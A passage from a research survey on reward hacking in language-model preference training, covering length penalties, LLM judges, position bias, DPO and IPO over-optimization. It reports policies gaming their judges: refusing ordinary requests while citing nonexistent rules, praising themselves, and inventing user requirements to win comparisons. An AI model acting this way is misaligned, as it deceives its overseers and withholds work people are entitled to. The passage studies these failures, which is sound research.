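|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence as a guide | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

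With the strongest penalty (λ = 8), the policy became less accurate and more confident, while its multiple-choice score stayed about the same. Training without the penalty produced neither change, so the penalty caused them. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

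The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence that optimization pressure shifted toward confidence. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers argue that reward models favor confident answers and penalize hedging, but they did not test whether this preference caused the change.

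The policy trained without a penalty had also barely exploited length. Its answers grew by only 12 tokens, under a limit of 256. The strongest penalty pushed answers well below their original length. At λ = 8, the penalty alone puts an answer 4 points behind one that is 50 tokens shorter. To offset that, the reward model would have to give the longer answer a 98% chance of being preferred. Such a strong penalty may simply have discouraged useful text.

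The paper's mathematical model suggests a simpler explanation than redirected pressure. It assumes that an answer's features are normally distributed under the starting policy and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If length has a weight of 1, removing it from the reward changes the average of any other feature by

−(covariance of that feature with length) / β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The feature's own weight in the reward does not appear in this formula. If longer answers contain more hedging, a correction for length therefore reduces hedging even when the reward model is indifferent to it.

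Lamparth and colleagues use this model to prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether the correction will work. They construct four starting policies for which every such test gives identical results. After training, two of the policies improve and two get worse, and one policy in each pair also picks up a side effect. The proof holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to sample answers from the trained policies and measure both their quality and the features the correction did not target.

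The features to measure are those that vary with length. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing a personal conflict, answers that sided with the person were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the training runs showed no clear change in how often the policy gave in to objections. Miao and colleagues (2025) found another side effect of a length penalty under PPO. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining hacks were overly cautious refusals.

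Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. For five of these methods, including the DPO work by Park and colleagues, real quality fell in at least one reported setting. For 12 others, quality improved after training, but the papers did not report enough about features the method did not target to rule out a shift to another bias. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a trained policy's answers.

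## Exploiting the judge and the preference data

Every comparative reward needs a source of judgments about which of two answers is better. This can be a judge that compares new answers throughout training or a fixed set of pairs labeled in advance. If the judge or the labels favor answers with a flaw, the policy learns that flaw from the comparisons.

### Training against judges that score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. The gold judge reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these examples. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, were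 first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and then trained with GRPO to match its scores.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO with groups of eight and lasted up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, but their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, yet every policy ended in severe reward hacking. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the hacking.

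With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it was misleading the gold judge too, although rising gold scores would usually count as success. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited a nonexistent rule as the reason, and added text endorsing the refusal. The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score. The researchers rewrote them several times to target this pattern, but the judge still did not detect it.

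A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
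| Reasoning, 4 billion, GRPO only | 85.1 | Hacking, as with non-reasoning judges |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters differ by less than one point, but only one of them was trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning makes a judge more effective. But the high gold scores came from misleading answers, so the small judge may also have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, and the same answers would then have fooled both. The other judges would have had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share.

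The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Judges that learned from short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse hacking than judges whose reasoning averaged 200 tokens. Neither led to gold scores as high as the judge whose reasoning averaged 982 tokens.

### The same test with judges that compare

Liu and colleagues then trained judges with 8 billion parameters to choose the better of two answers. The trained non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Each answer's reward was its win rate within its group, as in *Pref-GRPO*. The policy was again Llama-3.1-8B, and the gold judge compared its answers with those of GPT-4o.

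As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked its reward severely, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge got very high scores from the gold judge by misleading it.

The misleading answers also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing requests and 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. The table shows the scores with and without the benchmark's correction for style. The last two rows are commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

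| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 | 88.8 | 70.1 |

Both Llama policies scored about 90 on creative writing, but only the pairwise one also did well on the hard prompts. Its answers imitated the end of the text and contained self-praise. It also made up extra user requirements and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the other answer for missing them.

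When a judge reads two answers together, text in one can change how it evaluates the other. A judge that scores one answer at a time doesn't have this weakness, so reference-based rewards such as PAR, and win rates computed from separate scores, avoid it.

This study is close to a controlled test of the comparative format in language models. It changed the judge's task from scoring to comparing while keeping the same gold judge, source of training data, family of judges and Llama policy. The policy exploited the training judge in both formats, and whether the gold judge detected this depended on how the training judge had learned to reason.

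Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training, so the researchers tried only one policy and one size of judge. They did not measure whether comparison delayed hacking. The large gap on hard prompts is difficult to interpret because the pairwise judge had twice as many parameters as the pointwise one. The other two policies trained with pointwise reasoning judges did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard-V2, so the strategy does not emerge equally well from every starting model.

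### Position bias

A pairwise judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, a weakness that a judge of single answers avoids. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 language models released up to April 2026. Each model saw pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. The models deviated from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B), with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off where possible, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason first.

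A judge with a low average position bias can still give unstable verdicts, because it may favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Norman and colleagues therefore counted how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The median rate for 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench.

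Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias, was also the most consistent across such repeats.

Inconsistency rates are higher on other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising inside chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average, and even the best did so in 24.4%. For long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset.

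The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Haiku's verdict depended on their order, and in 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second.

Specialized judges can be just as sensitive to the order of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an instruction-following benchmark. Its accuracy was 75.8% in the original order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 52.7%, barely better than chance.

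### What judging both orders can and cannot fix

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results, as ArenaRL does. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) is stricter and counts a win only if both verdicts agree. Randomizing the order takes less compute and, Yu argues, leaves only noise. Training can also reduce the bias. Jia and colleagues' judge for *Writing-Zero* initially favored the second answer, but during its own reinforcement learning it came to choose that answer close to 50% of the time.

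None of these remedies affects a preference for something in the answer itself. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. Averaging both orders gives each answer the correct 50%. If one answer also contains text that fools the judge and raises its score by three points on the Bradley–Terry scale, then under this model it wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 90% when it comes second, which still averages to 94%.

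Requiring the judge to reach the same verdict in both orders would not expose the hack either. If the two verdicts are independent, the hack wins both 88% of the time, while two equally good answers get contradictory verdicts 58% of the time. The verdicts for the hack would therefore look like some of the judge's more reliable decisions.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that additional comparisons cannot eliminate a judge's systematic biases. They propose estimating the biases in a statistical model and subtracting them. This requires knowing which biases to include, and reinforcement learning may find others.

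Removing position bias does not necessarily bring a judge closer to human ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) attributes this to the judge's other biases and to biases in the human ratings. It also finds that order still matters when a judge scores answers separately against a written rubric. Balancing the order within the rubric changed which answer ranked first for 21% to 38% of prompts, even with the least biased judge.

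### How DPO and IPO learn from fixed pairs

When a policy is trained on a fixed set of labeled pairs, no judge scores its new answers, so it cannot search for answers that fool the judge. But it can still learn errors in the labels, and it can fit the pairs so closely that its answers get worse.

DPO works with the gap

Δ = log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)]

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, π the policy and π₀ the frozen reference model. The gap is zero at the start and grows as the policy comes to favor the preferred answer more than the reference model does. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lists the loss and the strength of its push on the gap:

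loss = −log σ(βΔ)  push = β · σ(−βΔ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap Δ has magnitude 0.5β when Δ = 0. It falls to 0.12β when βΔ = 2 and to 0.007β when βΔ = 5, but it never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

Conflicting labels would make the optimal gap finite. If nine of ten annotators preferred the same answer, the loss would be lowest at βΔ = log 9, or about 2.2. But if a dataset contains only one label for each pair, every preference looks unanimous, and the optimal gap is infinite for every β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of rewards: DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the KL penalty.

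In 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. IPO maximizes the policy's probability of beating answers from a fixed source, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. According to the derivation in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), this leads to the loss

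(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

The loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2τ), and training narrows any larger gap. This target follows from the bounded win rate. Suppose the fixed source produces each of two answers half the time, and everyone prefers the first. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, the first answer wins 75% of the time and the second 25%. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(win rate/τ), so the gap is (0.75 − 0.25)/τ, or 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, the odds of the preferred answer can grow by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148.

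A limited gap can be too small to correct the reference model. Suppose the reference model is 400 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. With τ = 0.1, IPO reaches its target while the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO orders every pair correctly only if the margin exceeds the reference model's bias on each pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also leave the rejected answer more likely, and that this is the correct optimum for its objective.

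IPO also bounds only the difference between the two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO does not keep either answer's probability close to the reference model's. If both answers become a hundred times less likely, the gap between them stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other answers that nobody compared.

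### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether direct alignment algorithms deteriorate in the same way as training on a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − βΔ), so it stops widening the gap Δ once it reaches 1/β but does not narrow a larger one. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

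For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With weak constraints, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of the first pass. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimization and stayed closer to the reference model, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, which suggests that removing the incentive for a wider gap is not enough and that IPO's pull back toward the target matters.

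The curves fit the formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found for reinforcement learning:

R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here R is the win rate, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. A quadratic function of d fit about equally well, so the data do not single out this formula.

For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so neither was a useful warning sign. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is also no theoretical guarantee that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

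Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the data constraining the policy too little. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. With a reference model that treats A and B alike, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives them equal probability. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes C, which no annotator has seen. In a small simulated task with a single labeled pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the data.

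These experiments used small models and one main task, though similar trends appeared with Gemma2-2B and dialogue data. DPO does not always deteriorate sooner than other methods. In Fu and colleagues' Llama experiment, it ended with a higher win rate than GRPO.

By 2026, researchers treated over-optimization in DPO as an established problem. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two earlier fixes. One replaces the usual KL penalty with a stricter chi-squared penalty, and the other adds supervised training to DPO. The paper's own method, PEPO, uses a pessimistic ensemble, and its guarantee does not require knowing how the answers in the dataset were generated. Such methods discourage the policy from relying on answers that are poorly represented in the data, but they do not correct labels that consistently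 favor the wrong answer.

IPO's bounded target also depends on which answers are sampled as opponents. A hack that usually loses to good answers may still have a high win rate if most of its opponents are poor. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to separate the effect of this sampling from that of the reference model, and to study how repeated training can reinforce itself.

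### The case for relative accuracy

Defenders of comparison can reply that judges make fewer mistakes when comparing answers than when scoring them, as Yu's lunar-lander tests found. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) adds that inconsistent verdicts do less damage than their frequency suggests. Six small judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, and the researchers checked the rankings against human ratings. Most verdicts that changed with the order of the texts involved texts of similar quality, where a mistake barely affects the ranking.

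Gemma-3-4B is the extreme case, giving the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs of readability texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across all the judges and both datasets, consistency on pairs far apart in quality correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90). Overall consistency had a weaker correlation with accuracy that could be due to chance.

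This is good evidence that position bias need not ruin a ranking. It is weaker evidence about training, because the answers in a group come from one policy and often differ little, and because nobody wrote the essays to exploit the judges. Brocai and Becker also ran a simulation in which every judge agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time. The rankings became much worse when the errors were on pairs that differed greatly in quality. A judge that prefers a worthless hack to a good answer makes this kind of error, and the policy will then produce more such pairs.

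A judge can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by guessing. Some critiques counted as flawed may have contained valid points that the human did not mention, so these percentages are probably upper estimates.

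Judges gave more accurate verdicts when they were rewarded for matching human critiques as well as for reaching correct verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.

### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

A second reply is that developers can keep labeling the policy's latest answers and retraining the judge on them, which can teach it to recognize a hack soon after the hack appears. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it lacks this correction. Pan and colleagues list this limitation among the method's main weaknesses.

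Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the principle, although the model they trained was itself a judge. Only part of their data had human critiques. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicted how well the judge's critique would match a human one. When MetaRM was trained only at the beginning, its accuracy gradually declined as the judge's critiques changed. Updating it at every step kept its accuracy high and produced better judges. The full method increased the time per training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and by 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

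These updates needed little new human labeling because a human critique of two answers can be used to grade any number of new critiques of that pair, whereas a policy that writes new answers needs new labels for them.

Wang and colleagues also used the trained judge to train a policy for 100 steps. On Arena-Hard-V2, they compared this policy's answers with those of a policy whose judge had learned from verdicts alone. The first policy's answers won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four evaluators, and they were also shorter. But 100 steps is a short test of resistance to hacking. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores began to rise rapidly only after 700 steps or more, and the misleading answers then did well on this same benchmark.

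Retraining also requires labels from a source that the policy has not yet learned to exploit. Yu's HalfCheetah experiment used exact comparisons, but Liu and colleagues' gold judge would not have worked because it gave high scores to the misleading refusals. Retraining a smaller judge on its labels would have taught that judge to reward them. Liu and colleagues recommend adversarial training, changing the judge's instructions over time, and combining several judges, but they did not test these defenses during policy training.
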